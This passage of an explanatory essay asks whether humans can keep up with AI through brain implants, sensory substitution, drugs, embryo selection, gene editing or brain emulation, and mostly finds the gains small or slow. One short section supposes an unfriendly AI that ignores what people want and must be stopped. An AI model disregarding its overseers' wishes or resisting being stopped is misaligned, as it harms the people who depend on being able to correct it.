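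Matt Angle, of Paradromics, accepts that people decide slowly but denies that this makes a crude implant sufficient. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the plate's seven characters come to only 56 bits. In the same way, an implant has to record many neurons in detail to find the few bits that express a decision. This is a good reason not to expect a cheap headband to read thoughts. But it doesn't support step 3 of Musk's argument, because recording more detail doesn't add bits to the decision.

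Angle also argues that experience is richer than decisions. He imagines a fairground game in which a screen shows a cat or a dog, and the player throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat or the right hoop for a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit decision. A blind and paralysed player could play with the help of a voice that says "It's a cat" and a robot that throws when he answers "Left", but he would miss nearly everything that makes the game fun. People who have lost their sight may want to see their children's faces, and a spoken description is a poor substitute.

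That is a strong case for giving patients better implants, but keeping pace with machines is a different matter, as Angle acknowledges. If only tasks counted, he writes, today's implants would already be fast enough for people to abandon their bodies and work through robots. He calculates that a 1959 telephone modem, which carried 100 bits per second, could transmit everything a person decides to do. He also doubts that feeding more into the senses would speed up thinking, and suggests, perhaps as a joke, that thinking itself is the part most in need of replacement. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* does dispute the figure of 10 bits per second, because a pianist reads the score, shapes the phrasing, listens and works the pedals all at once. Yet even if the true figure for a pianist were several times higher, a faster link would help only if she could use the additional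 bits per second for something other than playing the piano.

### Getting information into the brain

All these results come from reading the brain, which could help people send instructions to machines. To help people follow what machines do, an implant would have to write information to the brain. Musk acknowledges this difference when he says that two people could talk much faster through implants only if both had one, because otherwise the listener couldn't absorb the signals quickly enough.

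Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it because the current from a stimulating electrode excites whatever neurons are nearby, including those that should stay quiet. A recording electrode can pick up the pulses of individual neurons near it, which software can then sort.

Implants for the blind show how much this matters. In some forms of blindness the light-sensitive cells die but the nerve cells behind them survive, so surgeons can place electrodes in the eye to stimulate the surviving cells with signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of such work every patient was still legally blind, and that the main companies had gone out of business, leaving people with abandoned hardware in their eyes. They recommend a program that describes the scene aloud, since a person will extract only a few bits per second from it anyway. Neuralink is trying again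 further along the visual pathway, with a device called Blindsight that stimulates the visual cortex directly. Musk expects low resolution at first, but eventually sight that is sharper than natural vision and extends to ultraviolet and radar. Such a device could restore or extend a sense, but the brain would still have to look at the images one part at a time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answer "No" to the title question of *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book about superhuman AI. They write that screens already send information from the internet into the brain. A screen can show a 300-word page in a fraction of a second, but a person reading 238 words a minute needs about 76 seconds to read it. An implant that delivered the page faster would save at most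 that fraction of a second.

To do better, an implant would have to give a person the knowledge on a page without her reading it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would have to connect the new information correctly to her existing thoughts, beliefs and skills, and that scientists are far from decoding the "data format" in which a brain holds them. Someone who learns the French word for "dog" links it to a sound, a spelling, a grammatical gender and her memories of dogs. Nobody knows which connections between neurons would have to change to give her the word overnight, let alone the whole language.

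The format probably also differs from person to person. Neuralink hopes to combine its participants' recordings to build shared software that would work with any motor cortex, but Łysoń reports that models trained on several people's data have not yet improved anyone's control in live use. Intended hand movements are among the simplest things to read from a brain. If patterns found in one person's motor cortex don't readily help with another's, knowledge of calculus copied from one brain may be of little use in another.

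None of this makes loading knowledge impossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't say it is. Their argument is about which technology will arrive first. In their analogy, engineers could in principle build a cyborg horse that keeps up with a racing car, but they wouldn't have managed it by the time the Model T went on sale in 1908. Yudkowsky and Soares add that half-understood discoveries about how the brain stores knowledge might give AI researchers ideas before anyone had finished a device for people. And a person who could run ten computers by thought would still be competing with an AI that ran a million of them ten thousand times faster. That comparison is an illustration, not a forecast, but AI models already improve much faster than implants do. Between the Stanford result of 2023 and Neuralink's of 2026, the speed of speech implants rose by about a fifth. At the trend since 2019, the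 length of task that AI models can complete grows nearly fiftyfold in three years.

### Ultrasound, molecules and nanobots

Sam Altman has co-founded Merge Labs, a competitor to Neuralink. Bloomberg Law's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reported in January that the company had raised $252 million from investors who expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. One of the investors was OpenAI, Altman's main company. Its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that he is a co-founder "in a personal capacity" and that Merge will develop interfaces with much higher bandwidth. Altman therefore stands to gain from selling both AI and interfaces meant to help people keep up with it.

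Merge plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of putting electrodes into brain tissue. It would send and receive signals with ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain. Researchers can already use ultrasound to detect changes in blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond, which is far too slow to follow individual pulses. Molecules could help if they reacted directly to a neuron's activity in a way that ultrasound could detect. Mikhail Shapiro, another co-founder, is known for work on tiny air-filled protein shells that reflect ultrasound and that cells can make if they receive the right genes. An interface based on something similar might cover far more of the brain than threads can, with less surgery. But it would also mean altering people's neurons, and Merge has not shown that such an interface works in a person.

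Ray Kurzweil's proposal is the most ambitious. He expects molecule-sized robots, called nanobots, to enter the brain through its capillaries and connect the upper layers of the cortex wirelessly to computers in the cloud. He predicts that this will happen in the 2030s and that the combination will have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

Kurzweil wants to add cortex, whereas Musk wants a faster connection to the cortex people already have. If the additional thinking took place in the cloud, the limit of 10 bits per second wouldn't apply to it, but the biological brain would still have to learn the results. If it learned them at its usual speed, the person would be much like someone who asks a chatbot and reads the answer. If it didn't learn them, most of the thinking would go on without it, and Marcus Hutter expects the biological part to become superfluous at that point.

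The dates also look much too early. In the summer of 2024, about 400 electrodes were providing signals in Neuralink's second patient. If each one counts as contact with a single neuron, reaching just 1% of the brain's 86 billion neurons by the end of 2039 would take a two-million-fold increase. The number of contacts would have to double every eight or nine months for fifteen years, whereas the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014. A new method such as nanobots might allow a sudden jump, but nobody has yet built a nanobot that can do any of this.

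### Would more bandwidth improve alignment?

Musk's step 4 could fail even if the link worked. A faster link would give an AI more information about what people want, but it wouldn't make the AI act on it. Musk avoids this difficulty by assuming that the AI is already friendly. For an unfriendly AI, the most important instruction is "stop". Anyone can already send that one-bit instruction by pressing a button, but noticing that something has gone wrong takes longer.

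The argument is more convincing for wishes that are hard to put into words. Someone who is having a house designed may know that she dislikes a plan but be unable to explain why. An implant that picked up her reaction to each room might guide a design program better than her description would. It is unclear how much better, because she could also point at the rooms she dislikes.

An implant would also need AI to interpret its signals. OpenAI expects Merge's devices to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals, much as speech implants rely on a language model to choose between "tea" and "key". The noisier the signal, the more of the message comes from the AI's prediction of what the person means. This works well for everyday requests, such as asking for a cup of tea, but worst for surprising ones. Someone who is correcting an AI is usually asking for something it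 didn't predict.

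## Can a brain learn to use signals it did not evolve to handle?

Even if engineers built a link as fast as Musk wants, the brain would still have to produce commands the link could transmit and make sense of the signals that came back. Present implants avoid most of this problem because the machine adapts to the brain, as Neuralink's decoder does. A link that gave people abilities they had never had would require the brain to adapt too.

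### Familiar and unfamiliar patterns

Neurons rarely act independently. Suppose neurons A and B receive the same input, so both fire 10 times a second when the input is weak and 20 times when it is strong. The pairs (10, 10) and (20, 20) are patterns of joint activity, or what both neurons do at the same moment. Either neuron can fire at either rate, but the pattern (20, 10) hardly ever occurs because both neurons are wired to the same input and speed up together.

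Now let the two neurons control a cursor that moves up when some number is positive and down when it is negative. What a monkey has to learn depends on how the implant calculates the number:

| Formula | At (10, 10) | At (20, 20) | What the monkey has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B − 30 | Down | Up | Nothing, if these patterns already go with down and up |
| 30 − A − B | Up | Down | To use each familiar pattern for the opposite direction |
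| A − B | Still | Still | To produce unfamiliar patterns, such as (20, 10) |

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, ran a larger version of this experiment with two macaques. They used signals from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex, and found that about ten numbers could summarise how the signals rose and fell together. A typical day went like this:

1. The researchers recorded the monkey's usual patterns and fitted a decoder, which turned the signals into the ten numbers and the ten numbers into a cursor velocity. The monkey could use it at once, and reached targets in about a second.
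2. After a few hundred attempts, they changed the decoder without warning. On some days they shuffled the ten numbers, so that familiar patterns moved the cursor in new directions. On others they shuffled the electrodes, so that good control required unfamiliar patterns.
3. The monkey practised with the changed decoder for 400 or 600 attempts. It had 7.5 seconds each time to hit one of eight targets and earn some juice.
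4. The researchers brought back the original decoder for another 200 attempts.

Both changes initially worsened the monkeys' control by about the same amount. The monkeys regained good control within hours when familiar patterns were enough, but hardly improved when they needed unfamiliar ones. Restoring the original decoder confirmed the difference. Monkeys that had learned a new decoder briefly performed worse because they had to switch back, while monkeys that had failed to learn did not.

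The number of possibilities to search does not seem to explain why the unfamiliar patterns were harder to learn. In the first monkey, shuffling the electrodes did create far more possibilities than shuffling ten numbers. For the second monkey, the researchers therefore shuffled the electrodes in ten groups, which made the two searches equally large, and got the same result. They also checked that both changes required individual neurons to alter their behaviour by similar amounts.

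In a statement from NICHD, a US government health institute, Patrick Sadtler compared the task to using an upside-down computer mouse, which a person soon learns to push the other way. The monkeys seem to have made a similar adjustment mentally. In a later study of the same kind of learning, Sadtler, Oby and colleagues found that the animals kept a fixed repertoire of patterns of neural activity and reassigned them to new movements, although a better strategy was available.

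### A week of practice, and a one-way path

In the 2014 experiment, the monkeys had only a few hours with each decoder. In 2019 Emily Oby and several of the same researchers gave monkeys longer. Carnegie Mellon University's *Brain changes when mastering new skills* describes how a monkey practised over several sessions, with some coaching, on a decoder that required patterns of neural activity it did not already produce. After a week it could control the cursor, and the recordings showed the new patterns that made this possible. The team thinks practice built new connections between neurons, as it might in someone learning a difficult piano piece.

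The limit found in 2014 was therefore on how fast the monkeys could learn. A week is a short time to gain a new ability, but moving a dot around a screen is a very simple skill, and the monkey needed a week of coaching to relearn it with about 90 signals.

Oby and her colleagues tested a different limit in 2025, asking whether monkeys could produce existing patterns of motor cortex activity in a new order. If the activity normally passes through patterns 1, 2 and 3, for example, a monkey would have to produce 3, 2, 1. Pecchia, in *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, reports that the monkeys could not do this, even when they could see their activity unfolding on a screen and would earn a reward for changing it. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) compares the activity to a roller coaster, which can't go backwards or leave its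 rails.

The university describes the monkeys' practice as "extended", but Byron Yu, one of the lead researchers, said the sequences are obligatory "on a one-to-two-hour timescale". A two-hour session would not have revealed that a monkey could learn new patterns in a week, so it is too early to say that the order can never change. Orsborn (2025) similarly writes in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* that these patterns of activity over time "cannot change rapidly".

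The result means that an implant user might be unable to send a command on the first day if it required familiar patterns in an unfamiliar order.

### Seeing with the ears or the tongue

While monkeys learning to move a cursor are producing signals, people who use sensory substitution learn to understand them, using hearing or touch to take in visual information. The best-known system, The vOICe, turns a camera's picture into a short burst of sound. It scans the picture from left to right, giving higher points a higher pitch and brighter points a louder sound, so a line that rises to the right becomes a rising tone.

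Beginners can get some information from these signals almost at once. In *How well do you see what you hear?*, Haigh, Brown and colleagues (2013) asked blindfolded people with normal sight and no experience of the system to judge which way a letter was facing. They did much better than chance on their first try and improved on their second. People with more musical training tended to do better, which suggests they were reusing a skill they already had.

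More complicated pictures take much longer. *'Visual' parsing can be taught quickly without visual experience during critical periods* describes a course in which a trainer played blind people the sound of a picture and asked them to describe it, or sometimes to engrave it so that they could feel what they had drawn. The training took an average of 71 hours, in weekly two-hour sessions over about eight months. The main finding was that people who had no sight in the early years, when vision normally develops, could still learn to separate a picture into its parts.

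The BrainPort delivers a picture to the tongue through a 20-by-20 grid of electrical contacts. In *Successful tactile based visual sensory substitution use functions independently of visual pathway*, blind users trained for 15 hours within two weeks. They started with simple objects, then moved on to letters, words and moving about. Their success did not depend on how much of the usual path from eye to brain was still intact.

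These results show that an adult brain can learn an entirely new code for shapes and positions, but they are less encouraging about speed. *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears* reports that sensory substitution is slower, less accurate and more effortful than natural sight or the ordinary use of the ears or skin, and that no study had shown users following several objects at once. The BrainPort also has only 400 points, compared with the six million cones of an eye, although The vOICe can handle up to 25,344.

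Sensory substitution also does not increase how much its users can attend to at once. Someone who listens to a picture of the street converted into sound has to hear it over the traffic and her companion's conversation. That is worthwhile for a blind person, but a sighted person who used her ears to follow a second screen would hear less of what was around her.

### The third thumb

The designer Dani Clode built a robotic thumb that sits on the edge of the right hand, opposite the natural thumb. The wearer controls it with pressure sensors under the big toes. Pressing with the right toe pulls the robotic thumb across the palm, and pressing with the left pulls it up towards the fingers.

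Clode and the neuroscientist Tamar Makin tested the device with colleagues at University College London. *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation* (Kieliba, Clode and colleagues) reports that 20 people trained with it for five days. They had it switched on for about three hours a day and moved it for less than half that time, or about seven hours in total. They learned to do jobs with one hand that normally take two, such as holding a cup while stirring it, and could touch the robotic thumb to their fingertips blindfolded.

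They could also keep a running count while building a tower of wooden blocks, adding one for each high tone they heard and subtracting one for each low tone. Counting did not detectably slow their building on the first day or the last, though they got the count wrong in 15 to 19% of trials. Counting up and down by one is easy, and Kieliba and colleagues expect that harder mental work would eventually interfere.

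A comparison group of 11 people did the same exercises with only their own five fingers. Nine wore a robotic thumb that didn't move, and the first two wore none in training. The group performed better than the people with the working thumb on every kind of training task except one, in which the robotic thumb held something and left the fingers free. So after five days, an extra thumb was usually a handicap. Kieliba and colleagues conclude that people need long practice to benefit from it, and a review of robotic limbs, *Impact of supplementary sensory feedback on the control and embodiment*, also calls for longer experiments.

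Training may also have changed how the brain represented the natural hand. In scans taken without the extra thumb, the activity patterns for the five fingers of the right hand had become more alike, while those for the left hand had not. The evidence that the extra thumb caused this is not strong, since the difference from the comparison group could have been due to chance. Kieliba and colleagues don't know whether the change is harmful. It might reflect poorer control, or the brain might be accommodating the extra thumb by forming patterns outside its old repertoire, as Oby's monkey did. Follow-up scans of 12 people 7 to 10 days later suggested that the change was at least partly wearing off.

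### Where do the extra signals come from?

People who control a robotic thumb with their toes cannot use it while walking. Makin and her colleagues call this the neural resource allocation problem. Pioneer Works' *The Invisible Hand* explains that an amputee has nerves that used to control the missing arm and can now control an artificial one. Someone with two healthy arms has no spare nerves for a third, so controlling one adds to the nervous system's work.

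A brain can control an extra body part very well if it has had the part from birth. *Augmented manipulation ability in humans with six-fingered hands* describes two people with six fingers on each hand. The extra finger has its own muscles, nerves and area of the brain. They can move it independently and do some tasks with one hand that normally require two, with no loss of control elsewhere. But they were born with the muscles and nerves and have practiced all their lives, while a person fitted with a robotic thumb starts without any of these.

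An implant can take signals straight from the brain, and an animal can quickly learn to control a single neuron. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, mice used one neuron in the motor cortex to control the speed of a device that brought them a reward, and they improved markedly in about seven minutes. The difficulty is finding a signal that nothing else needs. *Principles of human movement augmentation* gives the example of a third arm that a person can move at the same time as the other two. If neurons A and B already help to move her natural arm, and the third arm responds to A + B, the third arm will move whenever she reaches for a cup.

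The third arm could respond to A − B instead. That difference stays at zero during natural movements, so they would not move the third arm. But the monkeys could not learn to produce this kind of pattern in a few hours. The signals that are easy to produce are already in use, so the third arm would need ones that take longer to learn. Even once learned, the new pattern might disturb the natural arm, since both neurons are still connected to it.

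People who supervise machines are usually limited by their attention, so an implant that carried signals from a second machine would draw attention away from the first.

### Restoring an ability and adding one

Most successes with implants restore something the brain once did. In *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, a paralysed man with a spinal injury typed by attempting 30 finger movements, which a decoder turned into keys on an ordinary keyboard. With practice, his speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110, or about 22 words. The decoder's design and accuracy stayed the same, so most of the gain probably came from his learning. The skill was new, but it used movements that his brain had controlled before the injury.

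Restoring an ability is also easier for the engineers than adding a new one. They can calibrate a decoder by asking a user to try to bend her left index finger, but she wouldn't know how to try to use a sense or a kind of thought she has never had, so the decoder would have no data to learn from. The brain then has to do more of the learning, as it did with the robotic thumb. The speed records of speech and cursor implants are therefore a poor guide to how quickly healthy people could learn to use a link that gave them new mental abilities.

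### From cursors to abstract thought

Sadtler and colleagues suggest that thinking might run into the same limits as moving. They think combining familiar ideas in new ways may use patterns within the existing repertoire, while inventing a new kind of idea may require patterns outside it. This is a guess based on a small patch of motor cortex in two monkeys. It is somewhat plausible, because many neuroscientists believe that decisions and memories also depend on regular sequences of activity. But the areas involved in thinking may be more flexible than the motor cortex. *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* (Stine and Jazayeri, 2025) reviews evidence that the brain can adjust how its activity unfolds when a task depends on timing.

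Long practice does affect brain areas involved in thought. *Long-term learning transforms prefrontal cortex representations during working memory* describes three people who spent three months learning sequences of complicated images and briefly holding images in memory. Brain scans during the training showed changes in how the prefrontal cortex represented what they were remembering. This is evidence that the brain can adapt, but the changed representations are not necessarily faster or able to hold more.

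The strongest evidence that people can learn new codes for abstract thought comes from reading and algebra, which are much older than brain implants. Humans did not evolve to do either, yet millions of children learn both through culture. Learning them takes years, though, and a fluent reader still takes in only about 20 bits per second. A brain that learns to use a new kind of signal may therefore be no faster with it than with the old kinds.

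Learners also get much less feedback in abstract subjects. A monkey found out within 7.5 seconds whether it had hit the target, and could try 600 times in a session. Suppose an implant sent a mathematician signals representing the steps of a machine's proof, and she needed an hour to check whether she had understood each step. Six hundred attempts would take her 15 working weeks. Simpler exercises could speed up the early lessons, but a machine would probably have to design them if no person had yet understood the ideas.

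Once she had learned the code, she would want it to stay the same. *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* (Ganguly and Carmena, 2009) found that learned control of a device becomes stable, easy to recall and resistant to interference. But companies replace their AI models every few months, and the internal signals of one model may not mean the same thing in the next. Engineers could translate each new model's signals into the code she already knew, but any idea that didn't fit the code would need a long explanation or more training, as it does now when a model explains itself in English.

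## Could human brains be improved or copied quickly enough?

If people need weeks or years to learn a new code, and then use it no faster than the old one, perhaps their brains could be improved instead. The quickest thing to try is a pill. Students and office workers already take prescription stimulants to concentrate. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that gave three of these drugs to healthy adults who were not short of sleep.

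Each effect is the gap between the drug and a placebo divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Methylphenidate, best known as Ritalin, had an effect of 0.21, which would lift an average person from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Modafinil had an effect of 0.12, and dextroamphetamine had none. The largest benefit was to recall, where methylphenidate's effect of 0.43 would lift the same person to the 67th percentile.

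Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, suspected that earlier tests were too easy to resemble real work. They asked 40 people to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed within a weight limit. Such problems quickly become very hard as the number of items grows. Each person was tested four times, taking a different drug or a placebo each time. They solved about half the problems, with no clear difference between the drugs and the placebo. But on the drugs they packed slightly less value on average and gained less from each move. On methylphenidate they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on a placebo. People who were more efficient than average on the placebo tended to be less efficient than average on a drug.

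The drugs seem to have made people try harder without making them think better, which fits what *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) concluded about the brain. Working harder but finishing later does little to help someone keep up with a machine.

Electrical stimulation has about as much effect as the pills. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, pooled 23 trials in which healthy adults did mental exercises and had a weak current passed through electrodes on their scalps before, during or after them. Compared with the same exercises and a sham current, the real current had an effect size of 0.19 on working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. The benefit was clear only on the tasks people had practised.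 Lee, Lee and Kang (2023), in *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults*, pooled 56 studies of alternating current and also found small benefits.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and must decide which to transfer to the womb. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny estimated effects of a great many genetic variants. If the score predicts IQ, the parents can choose the embryo with the highest one. Their expected gain over choosing at random is

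expected lead of the best of *n* embryos × √(variance explained ÷ 2) × 15 IQ points

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts in the general population. The formula halves it because brothers and sisters share parents, so the genetic variance between them is only half as large, as *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains. The square root turns variance back into a standard deviation. The expected lead says how many standard deviations the best of *n* embryos is above the average one, and for ten embryos it is 1.54. With a score that explains 10% of the variance, the gain is

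1.54 × √(0.10 ÷ 2) × 15 ≈ 5 points

Companies now claim to do better than that. Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, sells predictions of height, hair colour and intelligence along with screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's newest model, from September 2026, uses about 7 million variants and explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability. Nucleus advertises a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The best embryo leads an average one by 7.2 points, almost exactly what the formula gives.

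Better predictors would raise the gain, but not without limit. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, common variants can explain about a third of the variance in existing IQ scores, which puts the ceiling at about 9 points for the best of ten embryos. Extra embryos help less and less:

| Variance explained | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
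| 19% | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 33% | 3.4 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

These are averages, and they assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child, which many do not. They also assume that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as the formula requires. In the general population, a score partly reflects upbringing, because parents who pass on certain genes also tend to provide certain homes. That part doesn't help distinguish siblings, who share a home. Nucleus did test its model on about 40,000 siblings, but all were of European ancestry, and such scores usually predict less well for other groups. Scores may also predict some abilities better than others. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found weaker predictions for nonverbal than for verbal ability.

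In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could tell which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus is appealing. Both sides could be right, because selection could produce an average gain of 7 points and still often miss the embryo that would have the highest IQ. Siblings typically differ by about a dozen points, mostly for reasons the score doesn't capture, so the chosen child may well have a lower IQ than one of the others would have had. Nobody has yet followed children chosen this way into adulthood.

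The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use, and that choosing embryos for traits such as intelligence was outside reproductive medicine. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* tested scores for breast cancer and also recommends against using them alone in routine care. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes scientists as divided.

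Other objections would apply even if the scores were perfect. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that screening companies push parents into making their children compete from the first moments of life, and *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) points out that some families are buying a possible advantage that others can't afford. Both objections are serious, but even without them selection would be a poor way to keep pace with machines, because 7 points would take an average child only to about the 68th percentile.

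### Editing genes and repeating selection

Selection can only pick from what the parents' genes produce, but editing could in principle go further. In June 2026 researchers changed the DNA of human embryos at the single-cell stage, when every later cell inherits the change. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that they used base editing, a newer technique that replaces single letters of DNA and often works better than earlier methods. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes other scientists' worries about what might follow.

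Base editing suits diseases caused by one faulty DNA letter. Doctors used it in 2025 to treat a baby with a potentially lethal disorder. Intelligence is much harder to edit because each variant has such a small effect. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, matching the 7 points from selection would take 35 edits with no harmful mistakes. The editor would also have to know which variants affect IQ. A variant can help a score predict IQ merely because children usually inherit it along with another variant that affects IQ. Such a variant is useful for selection, but editing it would not change IQ.

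The most powerful biological method on paper is to repeat selection in the laboratory. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected ordinary embryo selection to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years. They also described a way to strengthen it:

1. Select the embryos with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm.
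3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat, with each round taking perhaps six months instead of a human generation.

Shulman and Bostrom's figures correspond to a genetic score that explains half the variance in IQ. With such a score, choosing the best of ten embryos gains 11.5 points a round. Ten rounds would take five years and, if each gained as much, add 115 points, raising an average IQ of 100 to 215. They expected less because the returns diminish, and the score might also fail for combinations of genes that no living person has. No one knows what an IQ of 215 would mean, because the scale only ranks people against each other.

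The missing step is turning stem cells into eggs and sperm. In 2016 a Japanese team bred healthy mice from eggs it had grown entirely in a dish, but human eggs and sperm have proved much harder to grow.

All of these methods face the delay Hawking pointed out, because they produce a baby who needs about twenty years to grow up and begin research. An embryo transferred in January 2027 could be a promising graduate student in 2050. Even if AI companies replaced their leading models only every six months, they would do so forty times while the child was growing up. Drugs work within hours, but their effects are small and wear off.

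### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the wait by simulating a particular brain on a computer in enough detail for the simulation to think as that brain did. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from imitation with the example of a language model trained on a woman's diary. The model might copy her style very well, but if a friend asked it about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't, because it would reproduce the processes in her brain and not just their results.

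Making one would take four steps:

1. **Recording.** While the animal is alive, researchers record how its neurons respond to sights, movements and each other.
2. **Scanning.** After its death they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope.
3. **Reconstruction.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, or wiring diagram.
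4. **Simulation.** A program calculates how each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers adjust it until it matches the recordings, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body.

By late 2025, researchers had got much further with small animals than with large ones:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Recorded at once | Running models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in about ten worms | About half | Reproduce basic behaviour |
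| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands | Predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Scanned, with corrections under way | About 80% of the brain | Reproduce some eye and swimming responses |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples | Human-sized networks of simplified neurons |

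The human-sized simulations test whether computers can handle that many neurons, but they don't copy anyone's brain. Even in the cubic millimetre of human tissue, people had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells.

Researchers published a map of the roundworm's wiring in 1986, but forty years later nobody has completely emulated its 302 neurons. Electron microscope pictures show which neurons connect, but reveal little about how strongly one affects another or which chemicals they use. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows which of these details an emulation needs. In small animals, researchers can fill some of the gaps by recording the activity of most of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will do this in a mammal for the foreseeable future, so they hope to learn from flies and fish how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

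Cost is also a problem, though it is falling. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Another 165-fold drop would reduce that to about $52 billion, which is no more than a large AI company might spend on computing in a year or two. But fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

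Computing power may be the smallest obstacle to copying a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes one to two terabytes of memory. A single top AI chip can already do the arithmetic fast enough, but holding the data would take four to seven. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives 4,500 to 9,000 chips for a human brain. That is probably an underestimate, because human neurons have more connections than mouse neurons, but AI companies already run far larger clusters.

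An emulation could also run faster than the brain it came from. A real brain's speed is limited by how quickly chemicals cross the gaps between neurons and pulses travel along fibres. An emulation's speed depends on how quickly the computer can calculate, so if it works out each millisecond of brain activity in a microsecond, the emulation thinks a thousand times faster. It might still have only one thought at a time, but its 10 bits per second would become 10,000. It could complete twenty years of study in just over a week, and its owner could then make as many copies as the available computers could run. This speed is a long way off. Simulations of mammal-sized brains struggle to run even in real time, because chips spend so long fetching data from memory and from each other.

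### Survival or replacement?

If an emulation of an engineer's brain kept up with the best machines, whether a human being had kept pace would depend partly on whether the emulation was the same person as the engineer.

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person could survive by being copied into a computer. In *Artificial You* (2019), she considers a scan that leaves the original brain unharmed. An engineer goes home after the scan, while a program with her memories starts running elsewhere. The woman who goes home is plainly the engineer, so the program must be a copy. If the scanner had destroyed her brain, the program would have been exactly the same, and it is hard to see how her death could have turned it into her. Schneider thinks a person has to exist continuously in space and time, and sending a file to a computer breaks that continuity. She also thinks it is an open question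 whether a computer can be conscious. If it can't, the emulation might do excellent engineering without experiencing anything.

David Chalmers is more hopeful, at least if the change is gradual. In *The Singularity*, he imagines replacing 1% of a brain each month with circuits that do the same job:

1. In any one month, the person survives the replacement of 1% of the brain.
2. If she survives every month, she survives all hundred.
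3. So she survives the replacement of her whole brain.

Chalmers makes a similar argument about consciousness. If her experience faded as the circuits took over, she would still insist it was as vivid as ever, because the circuits would produce the same words her neurons would have. He finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience.

A sceptic should object to step 1. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but small losses can add up, and the same may be true of survival. Still, people survive the slow replacement of most of the atoms in their bodies, so gradual change looks much safer than a scan that kills the patient.

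Gradual replacement would not by itself help anyone keep pace. If every circuit does exactly what the neuron it replaced did, she thinks at the same speed after a hundred months as before. Running all the circuits faster would leave her thoughts in the same order, so it seems no worse for her survival than the replacement was. Chalmers's argument does not cover redesigning the circuits so that she thinks *better*, because it assumes that each new part does the same job as the old one.

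An emulation of the engineer could supervise fast machines at their own speed if it shared her judgement and values, and still did after a thousand years of its own experience, which would take only one year of ours. Whether the engineer herself survives may not matter for this purpose. Everyone else would have to trust the emulation, because they could follow its thoughts no better than those of the machines. As Torres complained about uploading, minds descended from people could keep pace, but the people who stayed behind could not.

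### Cyborg horses

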